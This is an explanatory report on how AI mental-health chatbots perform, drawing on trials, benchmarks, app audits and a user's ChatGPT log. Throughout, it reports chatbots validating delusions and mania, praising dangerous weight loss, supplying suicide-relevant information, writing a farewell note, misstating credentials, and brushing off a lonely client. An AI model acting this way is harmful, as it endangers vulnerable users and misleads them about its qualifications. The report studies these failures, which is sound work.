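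Language models can easily copy a therapist's tone, reflection (saying the client's thought back to them) and names for techniques, because these all appear in the words a therapist uses. ELIZA produced a crude version of reflection by matching keywords. Using a technique only when it fits is harder. Counsellors working with Iftikhar and colleagues saw models repeatedly label different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a CBT term for seeing things as either perfect or hopeless.

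Much of a therapist's work also happens outside the conversation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) draws 17 common features of good care from ten professional guidelines and treatment manuals. These include managing medication, helping with housing and work, keeping track of the case and getting a client into hospital when necessary. A chatbot can write "please see a professional", but it can't hand the user over to one unless someone has built a way to do so.

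Language models have poor memory even within a single session. Psychologists who reviewed model replies for Iftikhar and colleagues found some that did not take into account what the client had disclosed shortly before. A human therapist who did this would seem inattentive, and the client might well stop confiding in them.

### How Therabot's developers chose its examples

The Dartmouth team began work on Therabot in 2019. Its first two versions failed, and the failures show how much depends on the training examples. *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives the developers' account. They tested each version by telling it that they were depressed and asking what to do.

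The team trained the first version on posts from peer-support websites, where people with serious conditions console each other. Earlier research had linked such exchanges to better mental health, and the team hoped the model would learn to encourage users. Instead, it wrote in the first person about not wanting to get out of bed and wishing its life were over. Forum users often answer a despairing post by saying they feel the same, which can be comforting when it comes from someone with the same condition. A model trained to predict likely replies will learn to express that despair as well as offer comfort.

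In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Jacobson says the team obtained thousands of psychotherapy training videos for the second version, in which therapists talk with consenting patients or with actors. When asked what a depressed person should do, this version replied, "Mm hmm, go on." It had usually traced the user's problems to a parent by about the fifth question.

Jacobson called the results "comical", but the model was probably copying therapists quite accurately, since they often say "mm hmm". In person, clients can see the therapist's face and posture and take the sound as a sign that someone is listening, but as a typed reply to a direct question it doesn't give them an answer.

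The team then wrote its own examples. More than 100 people spent three years drafting hypothetical situations and replies based on treatments with good evidence behind them. Tessa's writers did something similar on a far smaller scale, but this model can adapt the examples to messages nobody foresaw. The experts could choose which situations to cover and leave out bad advice. They still had to imagine the users, and the dialogues recorded what the experts thought would help but included no measure of whether anyone got better.

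### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Within each category, the researchers randomly assigned people to Therabot, with daily prompts, or to a waiting list. Moore and colleagues report that the trial lasted four weeks, while The Star reports eight, perhaps because the newspaper included a follow-up period.

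Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Among users in the eating-disorder category, concerns about body image and weight fell by 19%, significantly more than in the control group. The Star describes these users as having an eating disorder, but Dartmouth describes them as at risk of one, so they resembled Tessa's intended users more than they resembled the people who visited NEDA's website.

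The percentages include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. People tend to join trials when they feel especially bad, and many recover somewhat on their own. If depression had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list (a hypothetical figure), Therabot would account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points.

As in the Tessa trial, comparison with a waiting list also cannot show what caused the benefit. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told The Star that chatting to ChatGPT, or even playing Tetris, might have had similar effects. Jacobson answered that a waiting list was "reasonable enough" because most people with these conditions get no treatment. But Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial with him, says the key difference between Therabot and models like ChatGPT is that Therabot is "purpose-built", according to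 the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (2026). Measuring how much that difference matters would have required a group using an ordinary chatbot.

Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as people rate their bond with human therapists. Torous considered this promising because a good bond with a human therapist is one of the best predictors of improvement. But the ratings reflect whether users felt the provider cared and shared their goals, and a chatbot that fluently imitates warmth could produce that feeling even if its advice were unsafe. Several participants told Therabot they loved it. Its developers had trained it to acknowledge this and ask why they felt that way.

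The trial provides little evidence about people in more danger. According to Moore and colleagues, it excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model acted as a crisis module, and clinicians reviewed all of Therabot's messages so they could correct false medical advice and deal with safety problems.

The Star says this review took place before the user saw the message. If so, participants saw only replies that had already been checked, and the trial would show little about the model alone. Review afterwards seems more likely, because clinicians would hardly need to correct advice that nobody had received, and because participants messaged Therabot in the middle of the night, when advance review would have required staff on duty. Participants would then have seen the model's own replies, but with someone available to correct mistakes. Dartmouth's summary says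 the technology is still "in critical need of clinician oversight".

Heinz now also describes a narrower use. In Valley News (2026), he imagines a patient leaving a therapy session with an exposure exercise (gradually facing something they fear) and the chatbot guiding them through it. A human therapist would still assess the patient and choose the exercise.

Another trial did include an active comparison. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that anxiety fell more among students who used an AI program for 12 weeks than among students in face-to-face group therapy or on a waiting list. But the group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than waiting did, which makes the result less impressive.

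### Woebot against ELIZA

In a 2023 experiment, Laura Eltahawy and colleagues compared the chatbots Woebot and ELIZA, a journaling app called Daylio and reading material about depression. After two weeks all four groups had improved on average, and the researchers found no difference between them in their main analysis, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. Common Sense Media was almost certainly referring to this experiment when it claimed, contrary to the main result, that ELIZA's users improved more than those of a purpose-built chatbot.

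ELIZA appeared to do better than Woebot only in a secondary analysis that looked at each group separately. ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four measures (depression, anxiety, positive mood and negative mood), while Woebot's users improved significantly only on anxiety. This doesn't mean that ELIZA's users improved more, because two nearly equal changes can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

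The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. The researchers recruited 120 students who described themselves as anxious or depressed, but only 65 remained in the analysis, 18 of them in each of the Woebot and ELIZA groups. The margin of error for the gap between two groups of that size, in standard deviations, is roughly:

**1.96 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.65**

The large review from November 2025 found a pooled benefit of only 0.35 from chatbots for young people. The experiment would probably have missed a difference of that size between Woebot and ELIZA, in either direction.

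Woebot was also a scripted chatbot at that time, so the result does not apply directly to language models. It gives some support to Torous's point about Tetris, because people who kept a mood diary or read about depression also improved on average.

### Moore and colleagues' test of unsafe replies

Moore and colleagues tested whether models meet the clinical standards in the documents they had reviewed. They used GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2, and gave each a long role prompt summarising good practice to help it perform as well as possible.

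To measure stigma, Moore and colleagues gave the models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. The models answered 14 questions about each description, such as whether they would work closely with the person or expect violence. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. None of the models showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. However, the questions come from a survey of public attitudes, and some concern decisions that therapists don't make, such as whether a client should marry into the family. The researchers acknowledge that such answers may not predict how a model treats a user.

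In the other experiment, which is closer to therapy, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. Each message had a simple test of whether the reply was appropriate. The researchers sent the messages both alone and inserted into transcripts of real therapy sessions. GPT-4o marked the replies, and on a sample of 100 its marks closely matched those of a clinician and a computer scientist.

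| Who replied | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| 16 human therapists | 93% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all symptoms | under 80% |
| The same models, suicidal thoughts | about 80% |
| GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, delusions | about 45% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots, all symptoms | about 50% |

One user mentioned losing their job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help with a suicide attempt. In one test, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and recommended a mental health professional, but still answered the question. Another user believed they were dead. Every model invited this user to say more, as a therapist might, but none told them they were alive. Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, referred to the user's "difficult feelings after passing away".

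The models did worse without the role prompt, but even with it they didn't meet the therapists' standard. Serena, a commercial chatbot trained on therapy transcripts, also fell short. It withheld the dangerous information but failed to correct the user who believed they were dead.

Noni's score of around 40% comes from only ten messages, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The figure for delusions is also out of date, since the newest models in Transluce's simulations reinforced delusions or mania far less often than GPT-4o did.

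### What practitioners saw in prompted models

Iftikhar and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, asked practitioners what they noticed over 18 months. Seven peer counsellors trained in CBT wrote and revised role prompts for GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. They played the client in 110 sessions and discussed the results in 60 group meetings. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, which the researchers made by having a model write the counsellor's next reply in published conversations with human counsellors.

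The practitioners found 15 kinds of ethical violation that better prompts had not removed. Some concerned style, such as replies so long that one psychologist compared a session to a lecture. Others were more serious. For example, when a client wrote that days like this were lonely and depressing, a model said it was unable to help and suggested a professional or a trusted person, without naming any service. The psychologist who reviewed this reply said it was a further rejection for a client who had already talked about being rejected.

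Another client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model replied that this was a significant pain and a heavy burden. The psychologists thought the client was out of touch with reality, and that the model made things worse by supporting her belief and never challenging it. On its own, the reply is ordinary reflective listening, and many human counsellors might have begun the same way, but they would then have asked what made her think so.

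The study shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because the counsellors were looking for faults and the client in the simulated sessions could not react to what the model had written. It also did not compare the models with human counsellors. An earlier paper from the same group, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), did make that comparison. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, the models followed CBT guidelines more closely than human peer counsellors but showed less empathy and cultural understanding. Following the guidelines closely is not always a strength, as the repeated "black-and-white thinking" label shows. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan) reports that eight professionals who tried Wysa and the companion chatbot Replika also complained of generic care.

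One peer counsellor said the model made quite a few mistakes but that she was "knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Most people who seek help from a chatbot lack that knowledge. Trained counsellors can have productive sessions with a model that would mislead a distressed beginner, because they supply some of the skill themselves.

### Tests of ethical conduct in 2026

More recent tests suggest that these problems persist in models newer than those in the Brown study. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which measures models against Australian professional standards, found that models widely misrepresented their credentials. Real therapists write as qualified people, so a model that imitates them may also claim to be qualified. The benchmark also found that models that refused more requests were not reliably more ethical, which fits the Brown psychologist's objection to turning a lonely client away.

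*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) in 1,058 Chinese mental-health scenarios. Each scenario targeted a particular area of professional ethics, and the researchers recorded whether a violation came in the model's first reply or only later.

| Area of ethics | In the first reply | Later, if the first reply was acceptable | At any point |
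|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, service arrangements and crisis management | 51% | 73% | 87% |
| Professional boundaries | 23% | 46% | 59% |
| Competence and referral | 15% | 55% | 62% |
| Confidentiality and records | 12% | 44% | 51% |

The last column follows from the other two:

**any violation = first + (1 − first) × later**

On competence and referral, 15% of conversations went wrong at the first reply and 55% of the rest went wrong later, for a total of about 62%. Three-quarters of these failed conversations therefore began with an acceptable reply. Many tests send one message and mark one answer, and such a test would pass all of the conversations that failed later. A model can easily open like a therapist, but it has to decide that a case is beyond it later, once the user has said enough to show how serious things are.

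These rates come from scenarios the researchers built to test particular rules, so ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often. Some of the rules also suit a clinic better than software. The seven models tested did not include the leading commercial ones.

### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Rottenberg had left her job as a health policy analyst and spent the summer of 2024 travelling. That autumn she became anxious, slept badly and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later her best friend found a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has shared the log with NPR.

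Most of Rottenberg's ChatGPT log consists of routine requests for help with recipes, job applications and puppy names. She also asked about medication and doses, and told "Harry" about suicidal thoughts that, according to her mother, she had hidden from her parents, her best friend and her therapist.

The replies sound like a therapist's. PBS's *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots* quotes one that begins "I hear you, Sophie", a phrase that the Brown practitioners singled out as formulaic. When Sophie told the program she had suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and sent a six-step plan that included professional help, a safety plan and the number of the US crisis line. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list. The program twice refused to write a farewell note to Sophie's parents, but wrote it the third time she asked.

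NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity. She said the program responded to what Rottenberg requested and not necessarily to her state of mind. If a client she knew to be suicidal had asked for a morning routine, as Rottenberg did, Whiteside would first have asked when the suicidal thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Reiley says the program never properly assessed the risk. OpenAI told NPR that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

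Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and that "she might be alive today". That is plausible, because confiding in "Harry" may have given Rottenberg enough relief to go on hiding her state from people who could have acted. But she might have told nobody even without the chatbot. Both Reiley and Whiteside say she was deeply ashamed of being unwell, and people concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed.

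The log fits both explanations. It is good evidence of what she disclosed and when, and of the questions and advice in the program's replies and what they left out. It does not show what she did outside the chats, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the crisis line. Above all, the log cannot show what would have happened that winter without the chatbot. A message saying that she had planned to tell her therapist but no longer felt the need would support Reiley's view, but NPR's account mentions no such message.

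Comparing many such logs would not solve the problem by itself, because families and reporters tend to examine logs after a death, and seldom after someone has confided in a chatbot and recovered. Researchers would need to follow a large group of users and similar non-users, and regularly ask both whether they had told anyone about suicidal thoughts. The program's omissions are easier to judge. A therapist who knew what "Harry" had been told and never assessed the danger would have failed in a basic duty, even if nobody could prove that an assessment would have saved the user.

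## Users whose age and diagnosis the chatbot does not know

Rottenberg told "Harry" about her suicidal thoughts, but many people with a serious condition never mention it to a chatbot, because they are ashamed, think it irrelevant or don't yet know they have it. Children may not mention their age either. A chatbot often has only the user's messages to go on, and two people who send the same message may need opposite replies.

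### Kind replies that make some people worse

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they might have left the stove on, and it replies that they almost certainly turned it off. Most people would feel better and stop worrying. But people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive fears and repeat certain acts to relieve them, and asking for reassurance can be one of those acts. The relief soon fades, so they ask again.

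The main psychological treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without checking or asking for reassurance. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that patients expect a disaster and have to stay uncertain long enough to discover that it doesn't happen. A quick, confident answer ends the uncertainty before they can learn this.

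Relatives also give reassurance, and symptoms often get worse when they do, but they eventually tire of being asked. A chatbot will answer at any hour, and a user who finds the answer unconvincing can ask for another. This argument is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn in treatment.

Sharing a user's excitement carries a similar risk in mania, a state of very high energy and confidence in which people sleep little, have racing thoughts and take impulsive risks. An enthusiastic reply to someone excited about a huge new project is welcome if they are simply happy, but it encourages risk-taking if they are manic. Common Sense Media warns that the family may also take longer to realise there is an emergency. A first manic episode in adolescence often marks the start of bipolar disorder, and the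 risk of suicide can be higher than in depression.

Praise for losing weight may help someone whose doctor advised it, but it encourages the illness in someone with an eating disorder, as Tessa did when it praised a user who planned not to eat. According to Common Sense Media, most deaths from eating disorders result from heart complications and abnormal salt levels in the blood, not from suicide. A user can therefore need a doctor urgently without saying anything that a crisis module built around suicide would detect.

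Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by treatment, such as an infection caught in hospital. It differs from a failure to help because the patient would have been better off without the treatment. A chatbot can cause such harm by making avoidance easier, for instance when a socially anxious teenager complains to an app about a friend instead of talking to the friend.

### When the average reply does harm

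Suppose a warm, encouraging reply is worth +1 to a mildly distressed user and −10 to a user with a hidden condition that the reply makes worse. If *p* is the share of users with the condition, then:

**average value = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p**

When 5% of users have the condition, the average is +0.45, and the reply seems to do good. When 10% have it, the average is −0.10. The average is zero when 1 in 11 users, or about 9%, have the condition. In general, a reply with benefit *g* and harm *h* has an average of zero when the share of users it harms is *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*), so the worse the harm, the fewer such users it takes to cancel the benefit.

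These values are invented. Even at 5%, many clinicians would refuse to make five people in 100 much worse so that the other 95 could feel slightly better.

The calculation should also use the share of reassuring replies that go to people with OCD, not their share of users. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1% to 3% of people have OCD at some time in their lives, far below 1 in 11. But people with OCD may ask for reassurance much more often than others. If 2% of users have OCD and they ask ten times as often, they receive 20 of every 118 reassuring replies, or 17%. The average value of a reply is then about −0.86, but an operator who counted users would conclude that reassurance was helping.

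A blander reply can be the better choice even when the warm one has a positive average value. If the bland reply is worth +0.5 to the mildly distressed user and −1 to the user with the condition, it has the higher average once about 5% of users have the condition. Tessa's makers did something similar when they replaced "Great!" with neutral thanks.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how the safety of a chatbot's reply depends on the user. They collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model then rated how safe each answer was, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose circumstances professionals had described. On a seven-point scale, the answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. They scored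 slightly higher for people with few vulnerabilities than for the generic user.

The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. They added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. Its size is uncertain, because a model did the rating and the researchers did not check its ratings against a large set of expert judgements. But the gap was consistent across all three models and both subjects, and it would probably be larger for people who don't know they are ill and so cannot disclose it.

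### The May 2026 test of five apps

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab looked for this problem in products that claim clinical expertise. Between January and April 2026, testers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. Three were consumer apps (Wysa, Earkick and Youper) and two were supervised school services. Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores around the end of testing.

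The tests covered 13 conditions and kinds of distress, including anxiety, eating disorders, OCD, mania, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Testers began with everyday worries about school or friends before moving to more serious problems. They sometimes stated a problem outright, sometimes revealed it over several messages, and sometimes mentioned it and then took it back. The psychiatrists reviewed every transcript.

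The assessors object that these apps behave the same way towards everyone. Most serious psychiatric conditions first appear between the ages of about 12 and 30, so a teenager who seems mildly unhappy may be in the early stages of one. Defenders often say the apps are for the "worried well", meaning people with mild distress and no underlying illness. The assessors accept that an app offering sympathy and breathing exercises is unlikely to do such adults serious harm.

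The consumer apps' most consistent failure, which the assessors call "missed breadcrumbs", was not connecting signs that mean little separately but together point to an emergency. One tester told Wysa about purging and extreme exercise, then mentioned a physical mark that clinicians recognise as a sign of repeated purging. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the user felt about the changes in their running and eating, but did not suggest seeing a doctor. In the eating-disorder tests, it started its crisis procedure only after a tester named a product used for purging. At another point, after a series of such signs, Wysa celebrated the user's weight loss and asked how to "keep that positive momentum going".

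A calculation shows how much a program loses by considering each message separately. Suppose 5% of users have an eating disorder, and each of four signs is four times as common among them as among other users. If the signs are independent, each new sign multiplies the odds that a user has an eating disorder by four. The last column values an encouraging reply at +1 or −10, as in the earlier example.

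| Signs so far | Chance of an eating disorder | Average value of an encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | +0.45 |
| 1 | 17% | −0.91 |
| 2 | 46% | −4.03 |
| 3 | 77% | −7.48 |
| 4 | 93% | −9.24 |

A program that doesn't store earlier signs starts again from 5% with each message, so its estimate never rises above 17%. Someone who exercises to extremes is also more likely to lose weight, so real signs overlap and the chance would rise more slowly than in the table. But a diagnosis doesn't have to be certain before the program stops congratulating the user, and with these numbers one sign is enough for it to stop.

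Wysa also missed signs of mania and psychosis. When a tester said they could see the future and felt "unique", it called this "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity". In another long conversation, the tester expressed grand ideas, racing thoughts and a greatly elevated mood, then announced a sudden trip alone into the woods without a phone. Wysa treated the trip as a peaceful break in nature. It did not suggest professional help in either conversation.

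The same difficulty arises after an alarm. When Wysa's crisis module asked testers about suicidal statements, they could press a button labelled "You misunderstood", and Wysa would accept the correction and change the subject. Tessa's user needed such a button when "hurting myself" set off a false alarm and the program would not return to the course. But a frightened 13-year-old who feels they have said too much may also press it. A clinician would ask at least one more question before moving on, which would delay Tessa's user by a few seconds and might keep the 13-year-old talking.

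### Wysa's reply and the limits of the test

Wysa's consumer app did not ask for users' ages, so it had no reliable way to treat a child differently. It answered a romantic message from a child's test account with "Age is just a number". When a tester posing as a 13-year-old said they wanted to get high, Wysa replied that it was normal to seek relaxation. The BBC had found a similar failure to account for age in 2018.

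Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, told Education Week that the free app is a "self-help tool for adults" with safety measures designed for that purpose (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*). Aggarwal denied that the app is unsafe but said the company had fixed one fault that kept it from finding a safety plan a user had made earlier the same day. Wysa has a separate service for children and young people, available only through schools and other institutions. Common Sense Media's poor rating doesn't apply to that service because the organization did not test it.

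The defence is weaker for the free app because its terms allow users from age 13, and one app store rated it suitable from age nine. Adults also develop eating disorders and mania, and a reply that celebrates dangerous weight loss is no better for them.

The test also has serious limits. Researchers posed as the users, and nobody measured whether the apps made real teenagers better or worse. The assessors describe patterns but give no failure rates, and they did not send the same messages to human counsellors. They also used a single account for each consumer app, so an app that remembered everything would have had a record of one user with an unlikely combination of illnesses.

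The argument that endless reassurance would harm people with OCD is based mainly on how the disorder works. The argument is reasonable, but nobody in the test had OCD, and a few conversations could not show a compulsion growing over months.

### An audit of 810 simulated conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in *Nature Medicine*, supports some of these findings and complicates the one about OCD. The researchers created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities with each of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). The aims included getting reassurance, having a belief confirmed and getting help with a risky plan.

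A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine general-purpose models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Its instructions were to stay in character while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Scores generally rose during the conversation, most steeply for the first two groups, probably in part because the simulated user kept trying to provoke a failure.

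The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, whose conversations scored significantly lower. Kempermann and colleagues had found that the same answer is riskier for a vulnerable person. The comparison with healthy adults suggests that vulnerable people also get worse answers, because the chatbot goes along with their beliefs and plans.

The low scores for OCD appear to contradict Common Sense Media's findings, but the two tests measured different things. Ten exchanges are too few to show someone returning with the same question every night for a month, and almost any judge would consider one reassuring answer harmless. Conversations with OCD users also tended towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance rather than obvious danger, which fits Zaboski and colleagues' account. These conversations became more worrying when the simulated user wanted to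 depend on the chatbot or asked for help with a risky action.

Newer versions of most models were safer than older ones, with the exception of xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore safest, average score at about 1, followed by GPT-5 at about 3. Because the simulated user and the judge were also Claude models, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's original score.

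The study also compared its automated judge with 27 clinicians, who rated 488 exchanges. The clinicians' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with each other's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as another clinician would, but clinicians disagree a good deal about which replies are worrying.

One experiment suggests a practical remedy. Researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer than in the original conversation, and a difference remained over the following five exchanges. A chatbot may not need to identify the illness if it can detect early that its own replies are becoming more extreme.

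All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the extra safeguards that companies build into their apps. Because the users were designed to be difficult, as in Transluce's simulations, the scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk.

### Chatbots and teenagers in an emergency

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested popular chatbots not designed for mental health. Ten were general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 15 were companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. One researcher posed as a teenager in three emergencies taken from medical training: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot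 had produced them.

| Share of conversations | General assistants (30) | Companion chatbots (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated clinically appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the user needed professional care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |
| Top rating for empathy | 93% | 42% |

The companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. The statistical tests treat three conversations with the same chatbot as unrelated, which somewhat exaggerates the certainty of the results, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by this. Ratings were similar across the three emergencies, so the kind of chatbot seems to have mattered more than the teenager's problem.

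Thirteen of the 25 services had a minimum age of 18. Only nine of the 25 had any procedure for checking age, and the researchers counted entering a date of birth as one. A teenager can pass that check by typing a false year, and the service then records the user as an adult.

Brewster told Science News that it is hard to generalize about quality because the researchers did not compare the chatbots with clinicians. In the same article, *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School asks whether the average teenager is at risk or whether these cases are extreme exceptions. Tests like this one can't answer his question because every simulated teenager is in an emergency.

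OpenAI now tries to estimate users' ages from how old the account is, when they are active, what they talk about and what age they give. Its system turns on extra protections for anyone it estimates to be under 18. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers opened accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but over many days the accounts never switched to the version for teenagers.

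*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which the user gets some added protection. OpenAI's account and the testers' could both be accurate if the testers stopped before the two weeks were over. The delay is still hard to justify, because leaving a child in the adult version without the strongest safeguards is worse than mistakenly denying an adult some features for a while. A plain statement that the user is 13 should be enough to switch the account to the teenage version until the system has more evidence.

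Even when testers used teenage accounts, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where they thought it should have. OpenAI replied that, in its own larger dataset, the number of hotline messages displayed to users under 18 had increased. That may well be true, but the number of messages displayed doesn't show how many users should have received one and didn't.

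### Good answers about eating and weight

General-purpose chatbots have handled some teenagers' questions about food and weight better than Tessa handled Maxwell's. For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025), Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15 and ran each script through ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the children were just curious about dieting, and others were upset about their appearance. Two were underweight, distrusted their parents and doctors, and wanted to lose weight quickly in secret.

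When a child kept asking for fast weight loss, the chatbots acknowledged the feeling but explained why this was a bad idea at that age. They discouraged drastic steps, said that health matters more than appearance, and suggested talking to a trusted adult or a health professional. Claude advised one of the two secretive children to be honest with their parents about food. Because the scripts included ages, the chatbots could adjust some of their advice, which Wysa's consumer app did not do for the child accounts in 2026.

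The answers also had faults that would matter most to a child who was already ill. Much of the advice about healthy living was about controlling weight, and some of it encouraged eating less. The chatbots recommended professional support without naming a regulated service such as the NHS, and they gave lists of tips without asking any questions first. A child who wants to diet because her friends are dieting and a child who is hiding an eating disorder may both begin by asking whether they should lose weight. Asking "What made you start thinking about this?" could help tell them apart.

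The researchers ran these conversations between December 2023 and January 2024, so the models are now very old, but more recent evidence suggests the main danger remains. In the October 2026 tests, which used more than 4,000 prompts, ChatGPT generally did not give teenagers instructions that would help them maintain an eating disorder, but it was less reliable at recognising when they needed someone else's help. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without the parent receiving an alert. OpenAI told Fried that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

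## Users with another language, dialect or culture

A chatbot often cannot know a user's age or diagnosis, but software can easily identify the language they write in. The chatbot may still misread users who write in a dialect that was rare in its training text or express despair in a phrase that sounds mild in English. Its advice may also be impossible to follow in the country where they live.

### Idioms and translated scripts

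In Mexican Spanish, someone with suicidal thoughts may say "ya no le veo sentido", roughly "I don't see the point any more". Chacón Sartori (2026), in *EMPATH*, uses this phrase and others like it to test chatbots. The phrase contains no word for death or harm, so a keyword list translated from English would miss it. A list that included it would also flag people who no longer see the point of their job.

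A good translation can also preserve the writers' assumptions about the user's life. After it was repaired, Tessa responded to expressions of self-hatred by asking what someone who knows the user well might say about them. Even in perfect Arabic, that question would be little comfort to a refugee who has lost their family. Advice to see a professional can be just as unhelpful. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) reports that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants.

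### Crisis detection in Arabic and in translation

Language models learn from far more English than Arabic, and everyday spoken Arabic differs a good deal from the written standard. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences matter, using 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention line. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names. A language model then translated the transcripts into English, so the researchers could test other models on both versions. They counted a call as high risk if the helpline's operator recorded that the caller had a method, an intention or a plan in mind.

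Of the 60 calls in the test set, 18 were high risk. Without extra training, AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, identified none of them. It was still right 70% of the time because it answered "no" to every call. Llama 3.3, a general model, identified 11 when given the English translations. The researchers then trained five models on other calls from the helpline, once in each language.

| Model after training | High-risk calls caught in Arabic (of 18) | Caught in English translation (of 18) |
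|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, small | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5, medium | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3, large | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT, small | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT, large | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models caught more in English translation, and also did better on a combined score that penalises false alarms. This is surprising because translation can lose information but can't add any. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' greater exposure to English may make up for the loss.

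The evidence is thin, though. All five models were tested on the same 18 calls, so the table does not show five independent tests, and one call changes a model's sensitivity by more than five percentage points. The researchers also dropped 29 of 438 calls, about one in 15, because the translation was incomplete or malformed. A working crisis module would have to handle those users too. A typical call also ran to more than 700 Arabic words, which gives a model much more information than one typed message.

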